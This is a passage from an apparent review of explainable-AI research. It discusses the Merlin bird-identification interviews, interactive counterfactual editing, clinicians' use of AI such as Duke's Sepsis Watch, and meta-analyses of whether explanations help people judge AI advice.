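After seeing the mock-ups, participants described what they intended to do with explanations, and Kim and colleagues identified four uses besides understanding the output. The paper lists the participants who mentioned each use.

| Intended use | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to identify birds without the app | P1, P2, P4, P6, P7, P8, P9, P10, P11, P13, P15, P17, P19, P20 | 14 |
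| Deciding when to trust the app | P1, P4, P8, P11, P13, P18, P20 | 7 |
| Supplying better photos and recordings | P1, P7, P9, P20 | 4 |
| Giving feedback to developers | P13, P18, P19 | 3 |

The largest group saw the app as a teacher. They wanted to know which features it used so they could look for them in the field. They knew the model might use different features than an expert would, but this didn't worry them much. P1 thought the model might even draw attention to features birders had overlooked. P1 also pointed out that people usually learn birding from mentors, that not everyone can find one, and that an app could make the same knowledge more widely available.

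Kim and colleagues suggest that this interest in learning depends on the kind of app. Most of Merlin's users can't identify birds as well as the app can, but would like to. Recognising a face, as a phone does to unlock, is already easy for people, so few would study the phone's explanations to get better at it. Earlier experiments had found that explanations can help beginners tell two species apart, but interviews can't establish whether people would learn more from Merlin with explanations than without them. One participant, P20, thought a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would do real harm to learners by making them more likely to believe and remember the error. Another, P19, expected some users to "double down on the incorrect identification".

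Deciding when to trust an AI system is the use of explanations that XAI researchers have discussed most. Participants expected to be reassured if a heatmap covered the relevant parts of the bird, or if the example photos looked like their own. They expected to be suspicious if a concept explanation listed a long beak for a bird with a short one, or if a prototype explanation matched two parts that didn't look alike.

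The four who wanted to supply better inputs hoped that an explanation of a mistake would tell them what to change. P20 wanted to "get the right answer out of the robot". The three who wanted to give feedback had more technical ideas. In the mock-ups for one mistaken identification, the prototype explanation had matched part of a tree. P13 imagined tapping the box to mark it as "not a part of the bird", so that developers could use the correction as a label. P18 wanted to tell the app which of several example photos looked most like the new one. All three belonged to the group of five who worked with or studied AI, and none of the other 15 participants suggested giving feedback.

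The paper's title refers to these last two uses. The two groups don't overlap and total seven people, half the number who wanted to learn. The desire to help the AI is therefore less common in the interviews than the title suggests, although the paper's evidence for it also includes habits people had formed before the study.

These numbers are best read as a record of what came up in conversation, not as estimates of how common each view is among Merlin's users. The team selected people for variety and recruited partly through channels for AI researchers, so a quarter of the participants had AI backgrounds, which must be much rarer among birders in general. The lists show who brought up a use, and someone who did not bring it up may still have agreed with it. P5 and P17 are not listed among those who wanted to decide when to trust the app, but elsewhere in the paper both say that example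 photos would help them do so. P11 is not listed among those who wanted to supply better inputs, but complained that heatmaps did not help with this.

These answers also call for caution because they describe intentions. When the interviewers tested participants' curiosity by asking what effort they would make, half turned out to be less interested than their survey answers implied. The paper reports no similar test for the four uses. A person who says she would study an explanation to learn about wrens may well ignore it once she has the bird's name.

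### Why participants liked prototypes and found heatmaps unhelpful

Fourteen participants chose the prototype explanation as their favourite, and eleven of them were also among the fourteen who wanted to learn. They liked seeing the bird divided into parts, because birders identify birds this way and teach each other to do it. Most participants also liked concept explanations, which break the bird into parts too. But a prototype shows where on the bird to look, and it "skips over the whole language issue", as P4 put it.

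Experienced birders found terms in the concept mock-ups, such as "white body" and "long beak", too general and asked for the words they would use themselves, such as rump, cap and wingbar. The scores beside the concepts also confused people. P6, who worked with AI, had no idea whether 1.7 was a good score, and P16 admitted to tuning out when there were too many numbers.

Some participants criticized the prototypes. The boxes cluttered the picture, and it wasn't always clear what a matched region was supposed to show. Some matches were of feet, which P1 noted are of little use for telling species apart. Kim and colleagues suggest a design that would address most of these problems. It would put boxes on the photo, show a short written label when the user taps one, use a small set of prototypes that birders have helped to choose, and show scores only to those who want them.

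Participants found the example-based explanation easy to understand but not very informative. Merlin already displays photos of each species it suggests, and two participants preferred those because somebody had selected them for quality. P19 worried that a beginner would compare photos of species that differ only in small details and reach the wrong conclusion.

Participants disagreed most about the heatmaps. Some found them attractive and quick to read, and P19 learned something useful from the wren's heatmap, which did not highlight the bird's white eyebrow. But ten participants thought the heatmaps were too coarse, and a common remark was that they simply highlighted the bird.

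P9 and P11 also complained that a heatmap does not show the user what to do differently. P9 asked of both heatmaps and examples, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Suppose the map for the misnamed wren covers its head and back. The user could crop the photo more closely, brighten it, or wait for the bird to turn sideways, but the map gives her no reason to prefer one option over another. The map marks where the model found evidence for House Wren, but she needs to know why the model did not find enough evidence for Marsh Wren.

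Participants preferred prototypes mainly for learning about birds and for checking the app's answers. It is less clear that prototypes help users supply better inputs. Only P20 expected them to, and Kim and colleagues don't list this benefit in their summary of the praise for any form of explanation.

Participants also based this preference on mock-ups. No model had produced them, so their faithfulness could not be measured. Participants praised them for resembling human reasoning, which is a judgement of plausibility. P6 and P10, who knew something about XAI, asked whether the concept explanation meant that the model really recognised concepts first and then birds, or whether a separate program had added the explanation afterwards. Most users would not think to ask this, though the answer would matter a great deal in a working app.

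### Usability and collaboration

Kim and colleagues distinguish usability from collaboration. An explanation improves usability if it helps a user make a better or quicker decision with the output she has, and it improves collaboration if it helps her make the AI more accurate. If a birder sees that Merlin missed the eyebrow and rejects "House Wren", the explanation has improved usability. If she sees that the eyebrow was in shadow, takes another photo and gets "Marsh Wren", it has improved collaboration.

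The word "collaboration" came from the researchers, who describe it as a theme they inferred from what participants wanted and did. Participants may instead have seen the app as a tool rather than a partner, and helped it the way people smooth out a crumpled barcode so that a scanner can read it. P20's remark about getting the right answer out of the robot suggests this attitude.

The distinction is useful because it changes what a researcher has to test. She can measure usability by showing participants a fixed set of outputs and counting how many they judge correctly, but to measure collaboration she has to let them change the input and run the model again. Most experiments on AI advice do not allow this, so they could not detect a benefit from collaboration even if it were large.

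To show what support for collaboration might look like, Kim and colleagues describe VizWiz, a 2010 system that let blind people photograph their surroundings and ask remote workers questions, such as where the can of tomato soup was. The photos were often blurred or badly framed, so the developers added software that prompted users about lighting, centring and distance, which helped the workers give better answers. VizWiz is a good example of helping users improve their inputs, but a weaker example of explanation, because the prompts gave instructions without explaining how any model worked. A birder who wants a better photo might likewise be satisfied with "get closer". An explanation would have to be more useful than that instruction, perhaps by identifying what was wrong with this particular photo for this particular model. The researchers could not test this because they had no access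 to Merlin's model.

Merlin's users can also easily be generous towards the AI, because they go birding by choice, can usually take another photo, and lose little when the app makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other applications.

### Editing the photo to question the model

Some Merlin users had investigated the app by changing an input and watching the result. In 2025, Panigrahi and colleagues, a group that included three researchers from the Merlin study, designed explanations that let users do this within the explanation itself. They recruited 24 people, six for each combination of high or low knowledge of birds and of machine learning. Every participant tried 12 mock-up explanations of bird identifications in sessions of about 90 minutes.

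The 12 came from combining three forms (heatmap, concept and prototype) with four ways of presenting them. The first presentation was fixed. The second had a slider that hid the less important parts. The third gave extra detail when the user moved the cursor over the explanation, such as the name of a body part or its place in the photo. The fourth let users edit the bird through six menus, one per body part, each offering the original appearance and one alternative, such as a red or a blue wing. An edit changed the picture and could also change the explanation and the predicted species. This was a counterfactual explanation in which the user, rather than a program, searched for changes that would alter the prediction.

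In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, users changed one part at a time and restored it before trying another. This makes cause and effect easier to follow, but it tests few of the possible combinations. Six menus with two options each give $2^6 = 64$ possible pictures, including the original, and a user who makes only single changes sees six of the other 63. If the model changed its answer only when the wing and the head were both different, that user would not discover it.

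Half of the participants found editing overwhelming or confusing. Eleven had trouble separating the effects of different edits, and nine mentioned the number of possibilities. Yet 20 said editing was useful for understanding how the model reasoned in general, and some wanted to continue with other birds, although the task did not require it. The fixed concept explanation, with its crossed-out concepts, confused 16 participants, but six of them worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the chart.

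The questionnaire gives less support to the idea that editing improves understanding. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four presentations. They rated editing higher than the other three presentations for providing too much information. They generally preferred the cursor labels, ranking them above both the fixed version and editing. The labels help people read an explanation but don't let them test the model.

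Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers allow only one edit at a time and limit the number of options. These limits would probably make the tool less tiring, but they would also prevent users from discovering how features work together. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believe.

The conditions of the study may have made editing look worse than it is. Participants had about two minutes with each explanation, and several wanted longer. But all of them had an academic or research affiliation, and people without one might find the tool even harder to use. In the survey, participants had to name the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation, so the study did not measure whether they became better at identifying birds or at catching the model's mistakes. Birders also could not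 use these edits to supply better photos, because they can't change a bird's body. They can control cropping, lighting and location, but Panigrahi and colleagues did not include edits to those.

### What Merlin shows its users now

Merlin's current help pages don't describe any feature that explains why the app chose a particular species. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology advertises identification tips, range maps, photos and sounds, which give information about birds, not about the model. Some species names carry a red or orange mark. According to eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of bird sightings, which hosts the help pages, the marks mean that the species is rare or uncommon at that place and time of year. A user might mistake them for a warning about the app's confidence.

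The model does produce scores. It also checks photos that people upload to the eBird website, and eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* says that it draws a box around each bird, names the species and gives each box a score that users don't see. Users see a suggestion only if the model is confident both that their identification is wrong and that another species, known to occur in the region on that date, is right. The developers decide how confident the model must be, and users don't get the confidence display that eight of the interviewed birders wanted. The same page advises people to treat a suggestion as an experienced birder's opinion and to keep their own answer if they still disagree after checking.

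If Photo ID makes poor suggestions, eBird recommends checking the place and date, cropping the photo differently, or searching again without the location. For sound recordings, eBird has advised getting close to the bird, staying still and quiet, and recording for at least 30 seconds. P1 and P9 had discovered much of this on their own. Because the advice is the same for every photo or recording, users can't learn from it which problem affected their own.

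Grant Van Horn, the lead developer of Merlin's sound identification, told Nakano in *The Power of Suggestion Part II* that users could not report a misidentification within the app. He encouraged them to upload the recording to eBird instead, with a comment on what Merlin had missed or misnamed, which helps the people who label recordings for training.

Some users submit the app's wrong identifications to eBird without noticing the errors. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* describes a volunteer in Maryland who checks unusual sightings for eBird and whose workload grew sharply as more birders relied on Merlin's sound identification. One report to eBird placed a Plush-crested Jay, a South American bird, in a Michigan back garden. The effect on the database is uncertain, because the app also picks up high-pitched species that many birders can no longer hear. P19 had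 a similar worry in 2022, that explanations might make users more attached to wrong identifications and so spoil the app's training data.

By July 2026, people had downloaded Merlin more than 40 million times, according to TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app will turn millions*, and the Cornell Lab was planning an update that would send the app's identifications to eBird automatically. Users would then contribute data without changing how they used the app.

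## Interviews and observation in hospitals and schools

Merlin's users rarely have to justify an identification, but a doctor who prescribes a drug or a teacher who places a student in a course is deciding for someone else, and a patient, parent or colleague may ask why. Researchers have studied explanations in this kind of work by asking professionals to imagine using an AI system, interviewing people who already use one, and watching them at work. Professionals who only imagine a system don't have to find time to use it, so what they say they would do may differ from what they do on a busy shift.

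### A catalogue of 60 actions

XAI researchers usually assume that people will do something with an explanation, but they rarely specify what. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) tried to list the possibilities by interviewing nine doctors and five computer science teachers online, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined treating a patient alongside other doctors in a large hospital, with an AI system recommending drug doses. The teachers imagined using AI, with help from other school staff, to place students in computer science courses of different levels. Each group looked at a mock-up screen whose buttons did nothing, and described what they would do with each part and what they would expect the buttons to do.

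From the transcripts, Mansi and colleagues drew 12 categories of information that participants wanted.

| Theme | Information wanted |
|---|---|
| The model's output | How this person's data led to the output; how different data would change it |
| How the system was made | Technical details and accuracy; the makers' assumptions about use; where the data came from |
| The user's surroundings | Outside sources she trusts; the qualifications of makers and other users; other users' experiences; who else is involved in the decision |
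| Accountability | How to get help or give feedback; consequences for the user; consequences for patients, students and families |

Only the first row closely resembles the local and counterfactual explanations that XAI researchers build. Participants most often mentioned outside sources, such as research papers and treatment guidelines for doctors, and state standards for teachers. A doctor can check a recommended dose against these sources, although they don't explain the model. Participants also didn't distinguish between the AI, its explanation and the rest of the screen, so if a doctor complains that "the system" doesn't suit her work, a developer can't assume she means the model.

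Of the 60 actions, 13 take place within the system, such as correcting a patient's data or requesting an audit, and 17 take place in the world, such as phoning a pharmacist or giving up the system. The other 30, which Mansi and colleagues call mental state actions, are changes of belief, such as thinking of another treatment or realising that the model left something out.

The drug-dosing scenario shows how one piece of information can lead to all three. Suppose the system recommends gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and lists the patient data behind the recommendation. Participant M6 wanted to use this kind of information to think of alternatives, particularly if the patient had already had side effects from gabapentin. If the list doesn't include past side effects, the doctor learns that the model may have missed them. She might then call the on-call doctor or the pharmacist, as three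 participants said they would, discuss the change with the patient's family, and finally edit the recommendation. A log of her clicks would record the edit but not the thinking or conversations that led to it.

Many of the actions are directed at other people. By the catalogue's definitions, seven of the 17 actions in the world involve informing, consulting, teaching or rallying others, and three of the 13 actions within the system involve consulting or informing others through it. M7 would take a pain specialist's rejection of a recommended drug more seriously than a third-year resident's. Two teachers expected to discuss a placement with a student's caregiver, and a third wanted school counsellors to consult teachers before acting on the AI's output. Even a technical figure could raise a question about people. When T1, another teacher, considered an accuracy of 95 percent, the question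 was what would happen to the other 5 percent.

Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mentions of changes in belief in the interviews, 82 percent of the total, compared with 270 of actions in the world and 200 of actions within the system. The method probably inflated this share, because participants were thinking aloud in front of a screen that didn't respond and had little opportunity to act. The share also depends on what counts as an action. When the interviewers asked M1 what actions would follow from knowing the model's variables, M1 said it would increase trust in the application and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

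Including beliefs makes sense, because a doctor can't ask a pharmacist about an alternative she hasn't thought of. But the catalogue doesn't separate useful changes of belief from harmful ones, so an explanation that makes a doctor trust a wrong dose would count as actionable. The catalogue is more useful as a list of predictions to test, which is how Mansi and colleagues propose to use it. A designer states which action each piece of information should produce, then checks whether users take it.

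### What clinicians said they wanted

Seven years earlier, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked similar questions of ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six in intensive care and four in the emergency department. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm predicting that a patient they had not been worried about would have a cardiac arrest within minutes. The emergency staff imagined a patient who seemed generally well but had a high-risk score.

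Clinicians wanted to know which features lay behind such a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement when the two disagreed. They also saw explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which fits the social actions in the later catalogue. Many wanted to know how certain the model was. They liked examples of similar patients for working out a diagnosis, but not for emergencies, when they had no time to compare cases. All ten said they would keep using a tool only if its predictions repeatedly matched what they saw in their patients.

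In later studies, clinicians liked explanations that listed the features they expected. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff saw SHAP charts, which show how much each input feature raised or lowered a prediction. Most found the charts intuitive once someone had explained them, though one participant had to ask what a SHAP value was. Many said the features agreed with their clinical experience, and one would have guessed the most important feature without the chart. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) found that local explanations increased their trust, especially when the features fitted what they already knew. However, they warned that such charts could be confusing and slow to read in a fast-paced setting, particularly when they had to work out how several features combined.

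This preference is a weak basis for choosing an explanation. A familiar list of features may reassure a clinician, but familiarity shows only that the explanation is plausible. The clinicians in Toronto wanted reasons mainly for predictions that surprised them, and the features behind those predictions may well be unfamiliar too.

### Pathologists who tested a search tool

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied pathologists using a working prototype called SMILY. Pathologists diagnose cancer from images of tissue, and when they are unsure, they often look for similar images from earlier patients. SMILY automates this search. A neural network converts each image into 128 coordinates, and the program returns the images nearest to the new one. These may resemble the new image in ways irrelevant to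 the diagnosis.

SMILY therefore has three tools for refining a search. The pathologist can crop the image to the part that matters, mark useful results to get more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To make a slider, the team had pathologists label images that contained the concept and then calculated a direction $v_c$ that separates their coordinates from those of other images. If the new image has coordinates $q$, setting the slider to $s$ moves the search to

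$$q' = q + s\,v_c$$

The program then returns the images nearest to $q'$, which generally show more of the concept if $s$ is positive and less if it is negative.

Twelve pathologists each examined six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three and a conventional search interface for the other three. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis, with a score of 4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two interfaces, but Cai and colleagues note that only a full clinical trial could detect a small difference.

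The team had built SMILY's tools to improve search results, but the pathologists also used them to test the algorithm. One kept getting images of an abnormal growth that can precede cancer and remarked, "Now I'm questioning myself." The results might have reflected something the pathologist had missed, or they might have been wrong. To find out, pathologists removed the feature they suspected of skewing the search and ran it again. If the strange results disappeared after they cropped out a second gland, for example, that gland was probably responsible. The pathologists learned something about how the algorithm behaved, although SMILY never explained its results.

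As with the editable bird pictures, a user may keep refining until the results agree with her. One participant worried about influencing the algorithm too much with the sliders. Recordings of these sessions are better evidence than imagined use because they show what pathologists did with a working tool. However, the pathologists had no patient waiting for the diagnosis and no colleague who was going to question it.

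### Nurses who explained an unexplained score

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a system called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop it within the next four hours. Patients with a score above 60 percent appear in red on a tablet. When the hospital introduced the system, a rapid response nurse in another part of the building monitored the tablet and phoned the emergency physician about each of these patients, and the physician decided whether to treat. About one in five of the patients in red had sepsis or later developed it.

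Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) helped build and evaluate the sepsis model they describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. They made no deliberate effort to explain the model's scores, noting that treatment guidelines for sepsis apply whatever the cause, that experts disagree about how to define the condition, and that doctors routinely rely on laboratory tests whose workings they don't fully understand. To earn trust, the team instead tested the model on the hospital's own patients, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and wrote a one-page fact sheet, in which they warned that the model gave no reasons for high scores.

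Physicians asked for reasons anyway. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. One nurse said physicians would ask why Sepsis Watch rated a patient who did not look septic as high-risk. The nurse could only answer, in effect, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

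The nurses worked around this by reading the patient's record before they phoned, so that they could answer questions. An anthropologist on the project carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, and this habit was one of the practices that the designers had not planned. One nurse described beginning a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the lactate test and antibiotics that the physician had already ordered, and then asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that workplaces generally adapt to AI in this way, through conventions that staff develop gradually and management can only partly prescribe.

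A nurse who makes such a call explains the patient's condition rather than the model. She may mention a cough when the score was based on something else, but her account is still useful because the physician can check each fact and decide whether to examine the patient again. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanation but a model's outputs do not, and that connecting the two takes considerable work.

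Under this arrangement, nurses often waited for more information before calling about a high-risk patient whose record contained little. Sepsis Watch is meant to give early warning, and this delay uses up some of the time it gains. An explanation of the score might help most in these cases, because the nurse has few other facts to offer.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe what the nurses did as repair work. The new system disrupted relations between staff, and nurses had to mend them by managing professional hierarchies and choosing their words carefully. Elish and Watkins argue that this work is often hidden and undervalued.

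The interviews at Duke also show how time, hierarchy and liability limited what an explanation could do:

- Time: One physician complained that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow". If a physician was resuscitating a patient, a nurse might have to wait an hour or two to get through. Nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call and to avoid shift changes.
- Hierarchy: One nurse would not argue with a physician who was unconcerned about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and the nurse had seen only a screen.
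- Liability: In the early weeks, some physicians feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

These details come from people's accounts of real calls, not from observation. Four of the 15 people Sandhu interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the paper's authors were named inventors of the model, so the accounts may be somewhat favourable to it.

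Physicians also formed mental models of the system without an explanation. One was sure that it weighted blood cultures heavily, because a call seemed to come an hour after every order for one. If so, the system was often reacting to the physician's own suspicion of infection. Several physicians asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. This is a form of outcome feedback, in which a person learns the correct answer after a case, rather than a request for reasons.

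After the interviews, the team gave nurses more space on the tablet for written comments and made the graphs of the model's risk scores less prominent. Nurses also no longer had to call physicians who had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

### Where imagined and actual use disagree

The doctors in the drug-dosing scenario talked about consulting colleagues as if someone would always be available. At Duke, consulting a colleague meant interrupting a busy person who had more authority than the caller. In the scenario, the person who sees the explanation also makes the decision. Emergency physicians at Duke never saw the Sepsis Watch screen, so any explanation on it would have reached them only if a nurse passed it on by phone.

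The findings on features also conflict. The clinicians in Toronto said they needed to know which features drove a prediction, yet Sepsis Watch entered routine care at Duke without showing those features. The case shows that a hospital can use an unexplained model if it has staff who can supply reasons from another source. It doesn't prove that the Toronto clinicians were wrong about their needs, since the physicians at Duke trusted the system less than the nurses did, and some said they needed to know how it had reached its predictions.

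The methods produced similar findings about trust. The Toronto clinicians predicted that their continued trust would depend on seeing a tool succeed with their own patients. The nurses at Duke reported that this happened with Sepsis Watch, when patients it had identified later turned up in their unit with sepsis.

Watching people use a real tool can also reveal questions that designers didn't foresee. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues had 12 art historians think aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image tool, without prompting them to ask for explanations. The art historians wanted to know what a button did, who had made the tool and whether it was learning from them. Sipos and colleagues added 11 questions to the bank that Liao and colleagues had compiled with designers' help.

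### How often people open explanations at work

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many nurses at a hospital in Taiwan viewed AI explanations about work shifts rather than patient care. In the second half of 2023, an AI system helped schedule 156 nurses in eight departments and offered them SHAP explanations. The nurses were affected persons, since the schedule decided when they would work, but only 82 of them (53 percent) viewed an explanation at least once per scheduling cycle.

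Nurses who used the explanations more were also more satisfied. The correlation was 0.456, which accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in satisfaction, but it doesn't show that the explanations made nurses more satisfied. Nurses who already liked the system may have been more willing to explore it. The schedules had also become fairer, as novices made up 27 percent of the nurses and their share of night shifts fell from 42 percent to 27 percent.

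The explanations may not have answered a nurse's most likely question either. SHAP explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on, but a separate program assigned the shifts, using those predictions, staffing rules and nurses' preferences. A nurse who wanted to know why she had to work on Saturday night would therefore have found only part of the reason. The viewing rate also doesn't show whether nurses understood the explanations they opened.

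Researchers have published many explanations of AI systems for patient care, but much less about how those explanations are used. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use in daily work.

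*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a development team and clinicians over time as they worked on a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. One team member was surprised that the clinicians did not demand detailed explanations. They wanted to know which patterns the AI had identified, and they consulted a graph of its predictions for successive five-second windows. For one infant, the system predicted a 76 percent risk, but the clinicians judged the risk low. The team took this as a sign that the graph helped clinicians compare the prediction with their own judgement. The clinicians were willing to overrule the system, but whether they were right would depend on how the child developed.

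## Experiments on accepting or rejecting AI advice

Nobody could yet tell whether the clinicians in the cerebral palsy study were right to doubt the system. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know. They can then measure how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, and whether an explanation changes either rate.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Participants see a case, such as a bird photo or a defendant's record, along with an AI's recommended answer. Some also see an explanation. Each participant then makes the final decision, and the experimenter compares the scores of those who did and didn't see an explanation. In some versions, participants answer alone first and can change their answer after seeing the advice, which shows whether the advice influenced them. In others, they see the advice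 from the start.

According to Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The name fits the user's role, since she can accept the AI's answer or replace it with her own. She usually can't crop the photo, phone a pharmacist or correct the model, and in most experiments she never finds out whether she was right. The design therefore tests whether explanations help with one thing Merlin's users wanted, deciding when to trust the app.

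The people who judge the AI's advice in these experiments are rarely experts. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Twenty of them used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Overreliance and synergy in 100 cases

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two standards to judge how well a person and an AI perform together. Human-AI synergy means that together they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, while augmentation requires only that they outperform the person alone.

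Suppose a user faces 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 80 of them. With only two possible answers, she corrects every wrong answer that she rejects. If she accepts $a$ of the 80 right answers and $w$ of the 20 wrong ones, her score is

$$\text{score} = a + (20 - w)$$

| What the user sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 80 |
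| Advice and a persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Advice and an explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 88 |

The persuasive explanation makes her follow the AI 92 times instead of 84, but her score stays at 80 because the four extra right answers cancel out the four extra wrong ones. A researcher who measured only agreement with the AI might call this explanation a success, while one who measured only overreliance would call it harmful.

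The explanation that exposes errors raises her score to 88, which is synergy if she would have scored less than 88 alone. To beat the AI, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. With this explanation she rejects 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones, whereas with advice only she rejected 8 of each.

When there are more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Both people always know whether the AI is right. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. With the AI, Avery reaches 82 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake 55 percent. They rely on the AI equally well, but their results differ widely because Avery is more accurate without it.

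A user's score can rise even if she hasn't become better at judging the AI's advice. If the AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, anyone who accepts them all scores 80 without reading the explanations. A user who would have scored 60 on her own will therefore score higher if an explanation merely persuades her to accept more advice. Fok and Weld found this problem in a group of earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In all of them, the AI was much more accurate than the participants.

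### What the pooled results show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If participants' scores typically vary by 10 cases in 100, a *g* of 0.2 means the two averages differ by two cases.

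On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time,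 and the two together 90 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the advice is wrong, which would mean that the users who could gain most from accurate advice are the least able to judge it.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared explained and unexplained advice across different experiments, so differences between the tasks could have hidden an effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares the two more directly. It pools 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, in which some participants received advice with explanations and others received advice without them.

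People who received AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people who had no AI (*g* = 0.52, 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice without explanations (*g* = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If scores typically vary by 10 cases in 100, the explanations added about one correct case. Most of the gain over unaided decisions therefore seems to come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation.

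Even this small benefit may be overestimated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were poor descriptions of how participants were assigned to groups and the removal of participants afterward. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 where Haag had some concerns, and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with unaided decisions showed no such pattern, so the overestimate seems specific to the added benefit of explanations.

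Haag also found no significant differences between the forms of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Because these are averages, some explanations could still work well for a particular task. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its form, but few of the studies had measured that fit.

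### Feedback

In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a classifier's heatmaps highlighted punctuation whenever the classifier was wrong. This pattern could help only users who found out which outputs were wrong, and in most experiments on AI advice, participants never find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and recorded whether participants were given the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included this outcome feedback. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

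In the August 2026 version of their analysis, Berger and colleagues report that synergy was clearly negative when participants received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Synergy tended to be positive when participants received both (*g* = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

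An explanation gives the user a detail to notice about a case, such as a mention of the background, and feedback shows her whether mistakes are more common when that detail appears. After 30 cases without feedback, she may know what the explanations look like but not which details are signs of a mistake.

But the evidence for it is thin. The estimate for explanations without feedback rests on 148 results, while the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24, which came from only four papers, going by the list in their supplement. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the comparison is correlational, and the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. One of the four papers, by Bansal and colleagues, used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Fok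 and Weld point out that the participants in that paper also outperformed both the AI and unaided people when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

Berger and colleagues did check whether other features of the experiments could account for the pattern. They added each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. With so few papers in the key group, that is only moderately reassuring, and they say themselves that researchers need to vary feedback directly. (Whether people keep what they have learned once the AI is gone is a separate question, which needs a different kind of experiment.)

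### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

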